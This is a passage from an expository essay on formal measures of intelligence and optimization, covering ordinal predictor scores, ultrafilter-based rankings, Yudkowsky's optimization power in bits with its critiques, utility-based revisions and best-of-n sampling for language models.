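| C | 3ⁿ | 4ⁿ steps | ω^ω | 2 |

A scores ω³ on the slow scale because it masters the levels for n², 2n², 3n² and every other multiple, and ω³ is the first ordinal above all of those levels. On the fast scale, A and B tie because there is no level between 2n and n × 2ⁿ. C is one step ahead of B on the fast scale but infinitely many steps ahead on the slow scale.

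We must also choose a sequence that climbs towards each infinite ordinal, and Alexander and Hibbard warn that unusual sequences can change a hierarchy drastically. If we approach ω by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the function for ω becomes 2ⁿ, and A and B both score ω even on the slow scale.

Alexander and Hibbard consider the ordinal scores meaningful because the gap between two scores reflects how much better one predictor is than the other. But ordinals don't add and subtract like ordinary numbers. Raising A's score of ω³ to B's score of ω⁴ means adding all of ω⁴, because ω³ + ω⁴ = ω⁴. A percentage increase makes no sense on such a scale, and the size of an absolute increase depends on the hierarchy. The scores therefore only rank the predictors, and which predictors tie also depends on the hierarchy.

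A predictor's running time also limits its score, because an evader can simulate the predictor in only somewhat more time. On the fast-growing scale, no predictor whose running time is polynomial in n can score above 1. This score therefore depends heavily on computing time, which Υ does not take into account.

The game also tests only one skill, prediction. To score a general AI, Alexander and Hibbard imagine ordering an obedient one to act as the predictor and cutting off all its other input. They admit that the AI might be poor at this game but very intelligent otherwise, and that one could use its chess rating just as well. They prefer prediction because it is linked to intelligence in general and because performance has no upper limit, since for any predictor one can easily construct another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more.

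### An election among environments

Alexander kept Legg and Hutter's agents and rewards but considered only deterministic agents and environments. His method compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either one a score. Each environment on an infinite list counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. This removes Υ's dependence on the arbitrary scale of each environment's rewards. In the earlier example with three environments, dividing all rewards in the two-bit environment by 100 put A ahead of B under Υ, but it would leave every vote unchanged.

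Counting infinitely many votes is harder. If the even-numbered environments vote for one agent and the odd-numbered ones for the other, both get infinitely many votes, and shuffling the list can give either agent any share we like. An ultrafilter settles such cases. It is a complete specification of which sets of voters win, and it must obey four rules:

- The empty set loses.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
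- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters wins.
- If two sets both win, the voters who belong to both also win on their own.

Ordinary elections don't follow the last rule, since two majorities of 60 percent may have only 20 percent of the voters in common. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it is needed here. Suppose one winning set prefers agent A to B, and another prefers B to C. Only the voters in both sets are certain to prefer A to C. If those voters weren't a winning set, A might beat B and B beat C while C beat A, so the agents couldn't be ranked.

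With finitely many voters, these rules always produce a dictator. If we split a winning set in two, the rules imply that exactly one part wins. With eight voters, keeping the winning half three times leaves a single voter who decides everything. This is closely related to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any voting system for finitely many people that meets a short list of reasonable conditions has a dictator. With infinitely many voters, the splitting may never reach a single voter, and logicians have proved that "free" ultrafilters, which have no dictator, exist. They have also proved that nobody can construct one explicitly.

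#### What the election guarantees

Alexander proved that every ultrafilter gives a consistent ranking of all agents. For any two agents, either one is ahead or they tie, and if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C. He also looked for "structural properties", theorems for inferring something about one agent's intelligence from that of related agents.

One such theorem concerns teams. Alexander defines a team of two agents as an agent that acts like the first member if its first observation is an even number and like the second member if it is odd. If each member of one team ranks above its counterpart in another, the first team ranks above the second. This sounds obvious, but it can fail when a measure averages rewards. Suppose that even and odd environments have equal weight:

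| Agent | Reward in even environments | Reward in odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A's rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B's rival | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of the rivals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Agents A and B each beat their rivals easily on average, but their team loses to the rivals' team because it uses each agent only where that agent is weaker.

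The election avoids this, but it has a drawback. Another theorem shows that a team always ties with one of its own members. Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments are a winning set, and the other half has no influence on any comparison. If the even-numbered ones win, an agent that excels in them and fails in the others ties with an agent that excels everywhere. The same happens if we divide the environments into a million groups, because exactly one group wins. In effect, an ultrafilter is a weighting that gives every set of environments a weight of either 1 or 0.

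A free ultrafilter also gives weight 0 to every finite set. Alexander had objected that Υ depends almost entirely on environments below some limit of complexity. In his election, if the ultrafilter is free, those environments have no effect on the ranking, whatever the limit, because there are only finitely many of them. Therefore, no finite series of tests can provide evidence about which agent ranks higher.

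Alexander's remaining theorems compare an agent with a version of it that stops acting once its total reward reaches a target, in environments where inaction earns zero reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent never ranks below its quitting version. If rewards can be negative, this no longer follows, because an agent that keeps acting may lose what it has gained. Which of the two is more intelligent then depends on how much risk we are willing to accept, which the choice of ultrafilter must also determine.

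Averages also have structural properties, although Alexander had doubted that anyone would prove interesting ones for Υ. Alexander and colleagues later showed that, for any weighted sum of rewards, an agent never chooses at random if every small change in its behaviour lowers its score. An agent that chooses at random is a mixture of two slightly different agents, and its score is the average of theirs, so they can't both score lower.

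#### The choice of ultrafilter

The ultrafilter is as arbitrary as the reference machine and harder to inspect. Any infinite set of environments is a winning set under some free ultrafilter. So if each of two agents outperforms the other in infinitely many environments on the list, one free ultrafilter ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher. When the list contains all deterministic computable environments, this applies to any two agents that act differently in a situation both can reach, because infinitely many environments reward each agent's choice over the other's.

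Alexander accepts this and calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" that covers attitudes to risk, the balance between early and late rewards, and other choices that a definition would otherwise have to specify. Different elections might then measure different kinds of intelligence. He presents the method as purely theoretical and unsuitable for comparing people. No one can write down a free ultrafilter and argue about what it favours, as they can with a reference machine.

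The basic election only ranks agents. Alexander and Pedersen extend it to ratios by counting agent A as at least twice as intelligent as B if A earns at least twice B's reward in a winning set of environments. Multiplying all the rewards in an environment by the same positive number doesn't affect the result, but adding a guaranteed reward can, just as it changes percentages on Υ. The ratio also depends on the ultrafilter, which determines the winning sets. If A earns twice as much as B in even-numbered environments and ten times as much in odd-numbered ones, A is either twice or ten times as intelligent, depending on which set wins.

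### The argument against real numbers

Both proposals lead beyond the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a continuous line. Hibbard's idea led to ordinals, and Alexander later noticed that with his election he had reinvented a standard construction of the hyperreals, a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small members. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real numbers may be the wrong structure for measuring intelligence.

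The argument uses the Archimedean property of real numbers, which is that any positive amount, however small, exceeds any given number if added to itself enough times. Suppose there is an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another machine Y that is significantly more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" always means a lead of at least one point, the scores in the series rise without limit, so some machine in the series eventually outscores Y even though Y is more intelligent.

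Among running times, each of n, n², n³ and so on grows significantly faster than the one before, and 2ⁿ grows faster than all of them. A predictor that could handle 2ⁿ would rank above an endless series of predictors for the powers of n. Ordinals can express this because they include a score above every member of an endless series. It is less clear whether general intelligence has the same structure. Alexander calls it plausible, as do Alexander and Hibbard, who add that it would not be easy to argue the opposite.

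Alexander extends the argument to the rewards themselves, which would affect the basis of Υ. Suppose a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on). The blue button is always worth pressing. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the wait between rewards eventually exceeds a million presses, and the red button looks better. A designer could make the rewards grow along with the waits, but Alexander replies that this means working out the right behaviour in advance and building it into the rewards.

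The best reply to the argument about intelligence is to reject the fixed lead of one point. The machines in the series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and Y could score 1, which would rank them all correctly. This always works if the agents are programs, because we can list all programs and give each in turn a fraction that puts it in its proper place among those already scored, since another fraction lies between any two. Alexander and Hibbard proved that no real-valued measure of growth rates can respect the order of all functions and also rise without limit, but their theorem includes functions that no program can compute.

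The reply preserves the order of the scores but not the significance of the differences between them. Alexander points out that scores of this kind must bunch together below a limit, so a step from 0.998 to 0.999 may be as significant as the step from 1/2 to 3/4. A defender of Υ can answer that differences in Υ still measure differences in expected reward exactly, and that equal gains in reward need not be equally significant. The argument also requires infinitely many machines. Any actual history of machines is finite, and real numbers can score finitely many machines in the right order, with each at least one point ahead of the one before.

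## Yudkowsky's optimization power in bits

Optimization power scores a single result in a single task, so it needs no weights for different environments. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts by observing that we can often predict where a capable agent will end up without knowing how it will get there. Someone playing against Deep Blue can't predict its next move but can be fairly sure it will win. By contrast, we normally have to follow every collision to predict where billiard balls will stop. Optimization power measures how small a target an agent can hit among all possible outcomes.

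The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes, a measure that gives each outcome its share of the whole, and a preference ordering that ranks the outcomes from the agent's point of view. We add up the shares of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, and the agent achieves its second choice. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The agent's first choice would score 3 bits, and the worst outcome would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good. Each additional bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means a share of about one in a million.

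An agent doesn't need to find the best outcome to get a high score. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Some arrangements would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla is not optimal. But only a tiny fraction of arrangements would make a vehicle at all, so its designers still score highly.

The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so multiplying an agent's rewards by 100 doesn't change its score, though it can change Υ. The drawback is that the score doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argues that we needn't fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

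### What a solved cube scores

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions reachable by turning its faces, and only one is solved. If all positions are equally likely, solving the cube scores log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65 bits. The smaller 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 positions, so solving it scores about 22 bits.

These figures assume we know what the solver wants. If the solver ranks positions by how few turns they are from the solved one, a cube one turn away scores about 61 bits, because only 19 positions are at least as good (the solved one and the 18 that are one turn from it). If the solver only cares whether the cube is solved, the same cube scores 0, because every position is at least as good as an unsolved one.

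The score also doesn't depend on how the cube was solved or how long it took, because the formula includes only the outcome, the preferences and the measure. A person who worked out the method, a machine that looked up the moves in a huge table and a child who got lucky with random twists all score 65 bits.

### Adding bits and reaching the ceiling

The bits for independent tasks add because their probabilities multiply. Solving two Rubik's Cubes counts as about 130 bits of optimization, since only one pair of positions in (4.3 × 10¹⁹)² has both cubes solved.

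For results short of the best, adding the scores also requires that a better result on one task can't make up for a worse result on the other. Suppose someone wants high numbers on two dice and gets two fives. A single die shows 5 or 6 a third of the time, so each five scores 1.58 bits, for a total of 3.17. If a pair is at least as good only when both dice show 5 or more, four of the 36 pairs qualify, and the joint score is also 3.17 bits. But if only the sum matters, a four and a six are as good as two fives, so six pairs qualify and the joint score falls to 2.58 bits.

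Because bits add, a robot that solves a puzzle twice scores twice as many bits, although it hasn't become any stronger. A commenter pointed this out on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the post in which Yudkowsky developed his measure a month later, and proposed separating the optimization an agent has exerted on one occasion from its power, the score we should expect from it. Without some such distinction, a machine would seem to become more intelligent just by running for longer.

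A finite set of outcomes also limits the score, to log₂ N bits if there are N equally likely outcomes. Once a machine reliably solves the cube, no successor can score more than its 65 bits. This limit doesn't depend on how important the task is. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings are equally likely, setting it correctly scores one bit. Another commenter describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. Even if the AI vaporized the coin and built a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin was gone, it would still score about one bit.

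Conversely, a larger set of outcomes can raise the score without making the task harder. For example, finding the shortest program that prints the human genome scores about 8 billion bits if the possible outcomes are all programs of up to a gigabyte, and about 80 billion if the limit is ten gigabytes. A commenter who raised this case observed that beyond a certain point, the size of the search space often doesn't affect the difficulty.

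### From optimization power to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it depends on the resources an agent uses and the range of tasks it can handle, as well as the number of bits. When a reader objected that amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent if bits were the standard, Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that he would have to be very intelligent to still shape the world as he wished.

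Natural selection has produced butterflies, which human engineers still can't build, but it needed billions of years and an ecosystem of millions of species. Engineers achieve their results with far less time and material. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their measure, so a machine that succeeds by looking up every answer in an enormous table can have a very high Υ. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the table would count as a resource and lower the machine's score.

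The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing optimization power by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". One mind might get 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably the better design.

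Random search shows how misleading the ratio can be. Hitting a 10-bit target takes about a thousand random tries on average, or roughly 0.01 bits per try. A 20-bit target takes about a million, or roughly 0.00002 bits per try. By this measure, the same method is about 500 times less efficient on the harder task.

It is also unclear which resource to divide by. Suppose two machines both solve the cube. Machine A takes 10 seconds and uses 100 joules, while machine B takes 20 seconds and uses 40 joules. A gets twice as many bits per second as B, but B gets two and a half times as many bits per joule. Seconds and joules mean the same for a brain and a computer, but physics has no rule for weighing one against the other.

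Yudkowsky considered several ways to set such an exchange rate. One is to observe how a mind trades one resource for another, but these trades are ambiguous. If a mind would rather have two units of processing power than one of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using processors. Market prices would give a common unit, but they depend on the intelligence of the traders who set them, so they can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy. Some resources also don't come in interchangeable units. For example, a writer who draws on a thousand different memories for an essay hasn't used up a thousand units of one resource.

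Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. Under this ordering, one agent ranks above another if it gets at least as good a result from the same resources. This avoids exchange rates, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. It also doesn't measure how large the differences between agents are.

The "cross-domain" part has no formula either. Yudkowsky contrasts beavers, which build dams, with humans and natural selection, which solve many kinds of problem. A commenter named Toby asked which set of domains Yudkowsky had in mind, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out doing better than average across all domains. Toby also asked for a worked example of intelligence as opposed to optimization power. Any single score would need weights to combine an agent's results in chess, engineering and every other domain, as Υ needs weights for its environments.

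### Choosing the baseline

The measure on outcomes is also a baseline distribution, because it represents what would have happened without the optimizer. Counting all outcomes equally is one choice of baseline, and it depends on how we divide the outcomes. Taking a Rubik's cube apart and reassembling it at random allows 12 times as many arrangements as turning its faces does. Against that baseline, a solved cube scores about 69 bits instead of 65. If the cube was one turn from solved and the alternative was a single random turn, the score is about 4 bits.

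When outcomes vary continuously, they cannot be counted, and the score can depend on how they are described. Suppose an agent wants to cut the smallest possible square, with sides of at most one metre, and cuts one with sides of 25 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good, so the score is 2 bits. If all areas are equally likely, the share is 1/16 and the score is 4 bits.

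Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, found it hard to define what would have happened without the agent, which would seem a natural baseline. We could imagine that the agent's matter is missing, that the agent is present but doing nothing, or that it never existed. These alternatives may be easy to describe for a computer program in a box, but not for natural selection or a forest fire.

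One of Altair's readers suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, every possible signal would be equally likely. This separates intelligence from physical power. A person whose arm doesn't respond to signals from the brain isn't penalized for failing to raise it, because random signals wouldn't raise it either. Altair objected that random outputs can be very destructive. A car with random controls lurches about and hits things, so a program that does nothing would, by comparison, get credit for avoiding crashes.

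Comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of this and later definitions, apply the idea of a missing agent to a robot that tidies a room. If the observer thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the tidy room scores 11 bits. The score would be 4 bits if the chance were 1 in 16, perhaps because a housemate sometimes tidies up. An observer who was certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot would have to give the robot infinitely many bits.

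Some commenters were uneasy that a fact about the robot should depend on an observer's beliefs. One defender replied that the beliefs stand in for a controlled experiment, in which we set up the same messy room many times and record what happens with and without the robot. This is a good answer for a robot in a room, but nobody can run the experiment for a machine that changes the course of history, so its score depends on a guess about what the world would have been like without it.

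### Inferring preferences

The same outcome can score many bits or none, depending on what the agent wanted. If we toss a fair coin 30 times, every possible sequence has a probability of 2⁻³⁰. Someone could claim afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit that mind with 30 bits. Hanson raised the general problem that almost any behaviour would count as successful optimization if we could choose the preferences to fit it.

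Yudkowsky's reply uses message length, much as Kolmogorov complexity does. Attributing a preference to a mind is worthwhile only if it shortens our description of what happens. Saying that a mind wants a particular random sequence takes about 30 bits, as many as the sequence itself, so the claim explains nothing. Most things we treat as agents keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so we can infer a goal from some of their behaviour and test it on the rest.

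Being able to describe a system's goal briefly doesn't always make it useful to talk about goals. If a coin lands heads every time, we could say that it wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts the same results. According to Yudkowsky, talk of goals is useful when a system still reaches the same end after we disturb it in ways that make its next steps hard to predict. He admits that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a machine and wouldn't need to mention goals.

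Some systems have no consistent preferences to infer. In evolution, one gene variant may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No ranking fits such a cycle, so the formula doesn't apply, and Yudkowsky says we can't interpret a system as optimizing while it cycles like this.

### Luck, knowledge and wealth

A lottery in which players choose 6 numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 combinations. Winning the jackpot with one ticket therefore scores almost 24 bits, slightly more than solving the 2×2×2 cube. The winner has shown no skill, but the formula does not separate skill from luck.

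By definition, the baseline has at most a 2^(−k) chance of scoring k bits or more. A single result of 65 bits is therefore strong evidence against pure chance, provided that we fixed the preferences beforehand and didn't pick the result from a huge number of attempts.

A result that is unlikely by chance isn't automatically evidence for an optimizer. A commenter compared this reasoning to the well-known statistical mistake of considering only how unlikely the data would be by chance. Suppose we know that any optimizer in a certain situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 trials.

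Repeated trials also reduce the influence of luck, since someone who solves 50 scrambled cubes in a row isn't guessing. The average score over many trials estimates an agent's expected score, although a short run can mislead. Yudkowsky also mentions judging the plan instead of the result, by counting the possible plans with at least as high an expected value. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor plan, even if the ticket wins. But this requires having the right probabilities and knowing how much the agent values each outcome, not only how it ranks them. An observer who knows less than the agent will underestimate its plans.

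Averaging doesn't remove every advantage that we wouldn't call intelligence. One commenter imagines a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then reliably achieve far more than Einstein. Hanson likewise asked how the proposed notion of intelligence differs from wealth and power. Dividing by resources is meant to correct for this, but it would require deciding how many units of resource a password is worth.

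### Tasks that a simple program can solve

Shane Legg, whose paper with Hutter had appeared a year earlier, objected to the measure in the comments under *Optimization*. He argued that the size of the target relative to the space isn't enough to characterize an optimizer. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes lead away from it.

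Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with any number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 possible values in each, the answer scores almost 1,000 bits, or 15 times as much as a solved Rubik's cube. Yet a program that adjusts one coordinate at a time needs at most about 100,000 steps.

Yudkowsky replied that how easy a task seems depends on the intelligence we start with. A much better programmer might find writing Deep Blue as simple as we find computing a well-known series of numbers, but the finished program would play exactly as well. He thought Kasparov's effort in each game should be compared with Deep Blue's, not with that of its programmers, who did their work once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. On this view, a program can exert a lot of optimization power even if writing it took little.

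Legg answered that this didn't affect his point. Yudkowsky had presented the bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", so something with a very high score should be a powerful mind. But a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could achieve massive scores. Yudkowsky maintained that the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used should not be confused.

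A side discussion in the same thread shows why Yudkowsky's formula can't capture Legg's distinction. A reader suggested converting hard search spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that sorting all the points by desirability would make finding the best one trivial, but that sorting them already solves the problem. Although sorting removes all the difficulty, the formula gives the same number before and after, because every outcome keeps its rank and its share.

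The dispute continued under *Measuring Optimization Power*, where Yudkowsky answered the objection with the example of a recently developed program that provably plays checkers correctly from the starting position. If tasks that a program can solve mechanically need no optimization, he argued, then playing checkers needs none, which he thought was clearly wrong.

Toby offered a harder case, which compares two tasks. The first is to output 10 million bits in which no two neighbours are the same, and the second is to output 10 million bits that make a nice song as an MP3 file. Only two sequences solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more sequences are nice songs, so a song scores fewer bits, even though composing one is much harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we see the pattern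 at once. It would be the harder task for someone who could only submit random sequences and learn whether they passed.

According to this reply, the number measures how improbable a result would be under random selection. Accepting this means conceding most of what Legg and Toby wanted, because no capable agent works by random selection. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which no one knows a fast general method. One can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success. A pocket calculator would then get as many bits as a machine that could quickly solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

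The same discussion considered exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and therefore gets the maximum score if it has unlimited time. The post defended the measure by applying it to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, instead of an abstract algorithm. At a billion positions per second, a complete search of the 2×2×2 cube takes about four milliseconds, while the ordinary cube takes almost 1,400 years. A one-hour deadline would therefore separate exhaustive search from better methods on the ordinary cube but not on the small one. With a deadline, the score reflects some of the difficulty that the bits alone leave out, but it also depends on the deadline chosen.

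### Baselines and reference machines

A baseline assigns weights to outcomes, as a reference machine does to environments, and the agent's behaviour determines neither set of weights. If two agents have the same preferences over the same outcomes, changing the baseline can make them tie but can't give the better result a lower score, because every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one. Changing the reference machine, by contrast, can reverse the order of two agents under Υ even though they pursue the same rewards.

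The sizes of the differences between scores, however, depend on the baseline. Suppose three successive machines achieve increasingly good results on the same task. Under one baseline, the shares of outcomes at least as good as theirs might be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the machines score 1, 2 and 3 bits. Under another, the shares might be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 6 bits. If agents have different preferences or face different tasks, changing the baseline can also reverse their order.

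One could also choose the baseline with a reference machine. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed weighting outcomes by Solomonoff's method, which makes those with short programs more likely. This would deal with Toby's example, where the score would fall from 9,999,999 to a few hundred at most because a short program can print 10 million alternating bits. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine multiplies the share of any set of outcomes by a limited factor. Since the score is a logarithm of that share, it would change by only a limited number of bits.

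For many tasks, though, the limit is too wide to be useful. If the interpreters between two reference machines are 100 bits long, the theorem allows a score to shift by up to 100 bits, more than the 65 bits for solving a Rubik's cube. A solved cube also has a short description, so this baseline may assign it a fairly high probability, and reaching it would then earn few bits.

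## Revised bit measures and the case of choosing the best of n

Yudkowsky's formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* scores an outcome by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, calculates that share from a baseline probability distribution instead of by counting outcomes. It also scores actions with uncertain results by averaging the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the action.

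This average can conflict with what the agent wants. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an agent and are equally likely by default. They score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits.

| Action | Expected value to the agent | Expected score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Secure the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
| Toss a coin between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

The coin toss gets the most bits, although it leaves the agent worse off on average than doing nothing. Securing the middle outcome is the best choice but gets the fewest bits. The formula does not reflect that the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best.

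### Versions that use utilities

The values 0, 3 and 4 are utilities, numbers chosen so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. In Stevens's terms, utility is an interval scale. A measure based on utilities should therefore give the same score whether we write them as 0, 3 and 4, as 0, 30 and 40, or as 100, 103 and 104.

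The review's own attempt measures utility relative to the worst outcome. The score is −log₂ of the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 because it and the best outcome together supply the whole total. It would still score 0 if it were worth 3.9 or 0.1. The reviewers wanted to give more credit to a second-best outcome that is almost as good as the best, but their formula never does this when there are three outcomes.

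The formula also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of zero raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. This pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's original one, because the other outcomes, measured from this new worst outcome, are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and the differences between them hardly matter. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up by the same reviewers, rejects the formula because of this dependence, but wrongly describes the effect as pushing the score towards zero.

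Another proposal in the review assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average length of a message that reports the outcome in a code designed for those probabilities. But each unit of utility gained counts as exactly one bit, so writing the utilities as 0, 30 and 40 instead of 0, 3 and 4 multiplies every gain in bits by ten.

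Altair had suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current size, so that constant optimization power would imply exponentially increasing utility. But percentage changes on an interval scale depend on where zero is placed, which is arbitrary. Securing the middle outcome raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3, or by 29 percent. If we add 100 to every utility, the same action raises it by only 0.7 percent.

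### Requirements that conflict

*Optimisation Measures* lists what a good measure should do:

- Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
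- An action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last requirement, which is informal, is that the measure should offer more than expected utility does without depending on irrelevant details such as impossible outcomes. The follow-up proves that any measure that meets the other six must be expected utility in different units, with zero at the default level.

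The example shows why, because securing the middle outcome has the same expected utility, 3, as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. The two must therefore score the same. If one scored higher, we could lower its expected utility by a tiny amount and it would still score higher than the other, which would now have the higher expected utility. By the averaging rule, the gamble's score lies three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best's. The middle outcome's score must lie there too, as its utility does, but Yudkowsky's formula puts it only 37 percent of the way up. Since doing nothing must score zero, the scores of the three outcomes must be −7k, 2k and 5k for some positive number k.

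The proof leaves k open, and it may depend on the baseline and the utilities. The reviewers concede that a clever choice of k might still give an interesting measure, so their result is evidence against such a measure and not a strict proof of impossibility. They also show which of the six formal requirements each proposal meets:

| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Fraction of utility | Altair | Garrabrant |
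|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | no | no | yes | yes |
| Multiplying utilities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a constant | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zero for no change | no | no | yes | yes |
| Higher utility, higher score | no | no | yes | yes |
| Averaging | yes | yes | yes | no |

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the averaging rule. It measures how much we would have to disturb the baseline distribution to reach an expected utility at least as high as the action's, and takes the smallest disturbance that would do. An agent that changes a great deal for a small gain thus gets credit only for what the gain required. The proposal measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

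D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all outcomes x

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q is zero if they are the same, and swapping them usually changes the result. Garrabrant's version puts the baseline first. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, an action that makes the good one 90 percent likely scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take that action makes the good outcome 70 percent likely. The averaging rule would give the coin toss 0.37 bits, half as much as the action, but it scores only 0.13.

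The measure gives a strange score of infinitely many bits to an agent that always gets the good outcome, because the baseline assigns half its probability to an outcome that now never occurs. Swapping the distributions would make the score 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's measure gives for setting a switch correctly.

Some readers questioned the requirements. One imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and escape. Under the requirements, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. The reviewers also suggest that the search for a measure may have followed the analogy with information theory too closely, and that a measure needs a clear practical use to guide it.

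### Three counts for the best of 16 answers

Language models are a practical case where the baseline no longer has to be guessed, because a model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model, ranks them by some score and keeps the highest. The baseline is the model's distribution for a single answer, and the optimizer is the selection. For n = 16, there are at least three ways to count the bits.

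Choosing the best of 16 answers can be measured as log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the length of a message identifying which one was kept. Selection can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so 4 bits is also the upper limit on how much it can favour any one answer. This measure depends only on n, the number of candidates, so it is the same whether the answers differ greatly or are identical.

**The expected Yudkowsky score.** This count measures how rarely a single draw would do as well as the answer kept. If no two answers tie, the share of answers at least as good as a random one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The winner has the smallest of 16 such shares, and its average score is

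(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) / ln 2 ≈ 4.88 bits

The winner's share averages 1/17, which corresponds to only 4.09 bits. The average score is higher because an occasional very lucky draw adds many bits.

**The KL divergence.** This count measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of answers, with the new distribution first and the baseline second. An answer better than a fraction u of the baseline becomes 16 × u¹⁵ times as likely. The very best answers become 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer almost disappears. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers kept gives

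ln n − (n − 1)/n = 1.84 nats ≈ 2.65 bits

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The result is below 4 bits because the winner is often a good answer but not one of the very best the model could give.

| n | log₂ n | Expected Yudkowsky score | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 256 | 8 | 8.84 | 6.56 |
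| 60,000 | 15.87 | 16.71 | 14.43 |

With n = 1 there is no selection and so no change, yet the expected Yudkowsky score is 1.44 bits instead of zero. For large n, each doubling adds almost exactly one bit to every count, but the percentage increases differ. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the first count by 100 percent, the second by 81 percent and the third by 148 percent.

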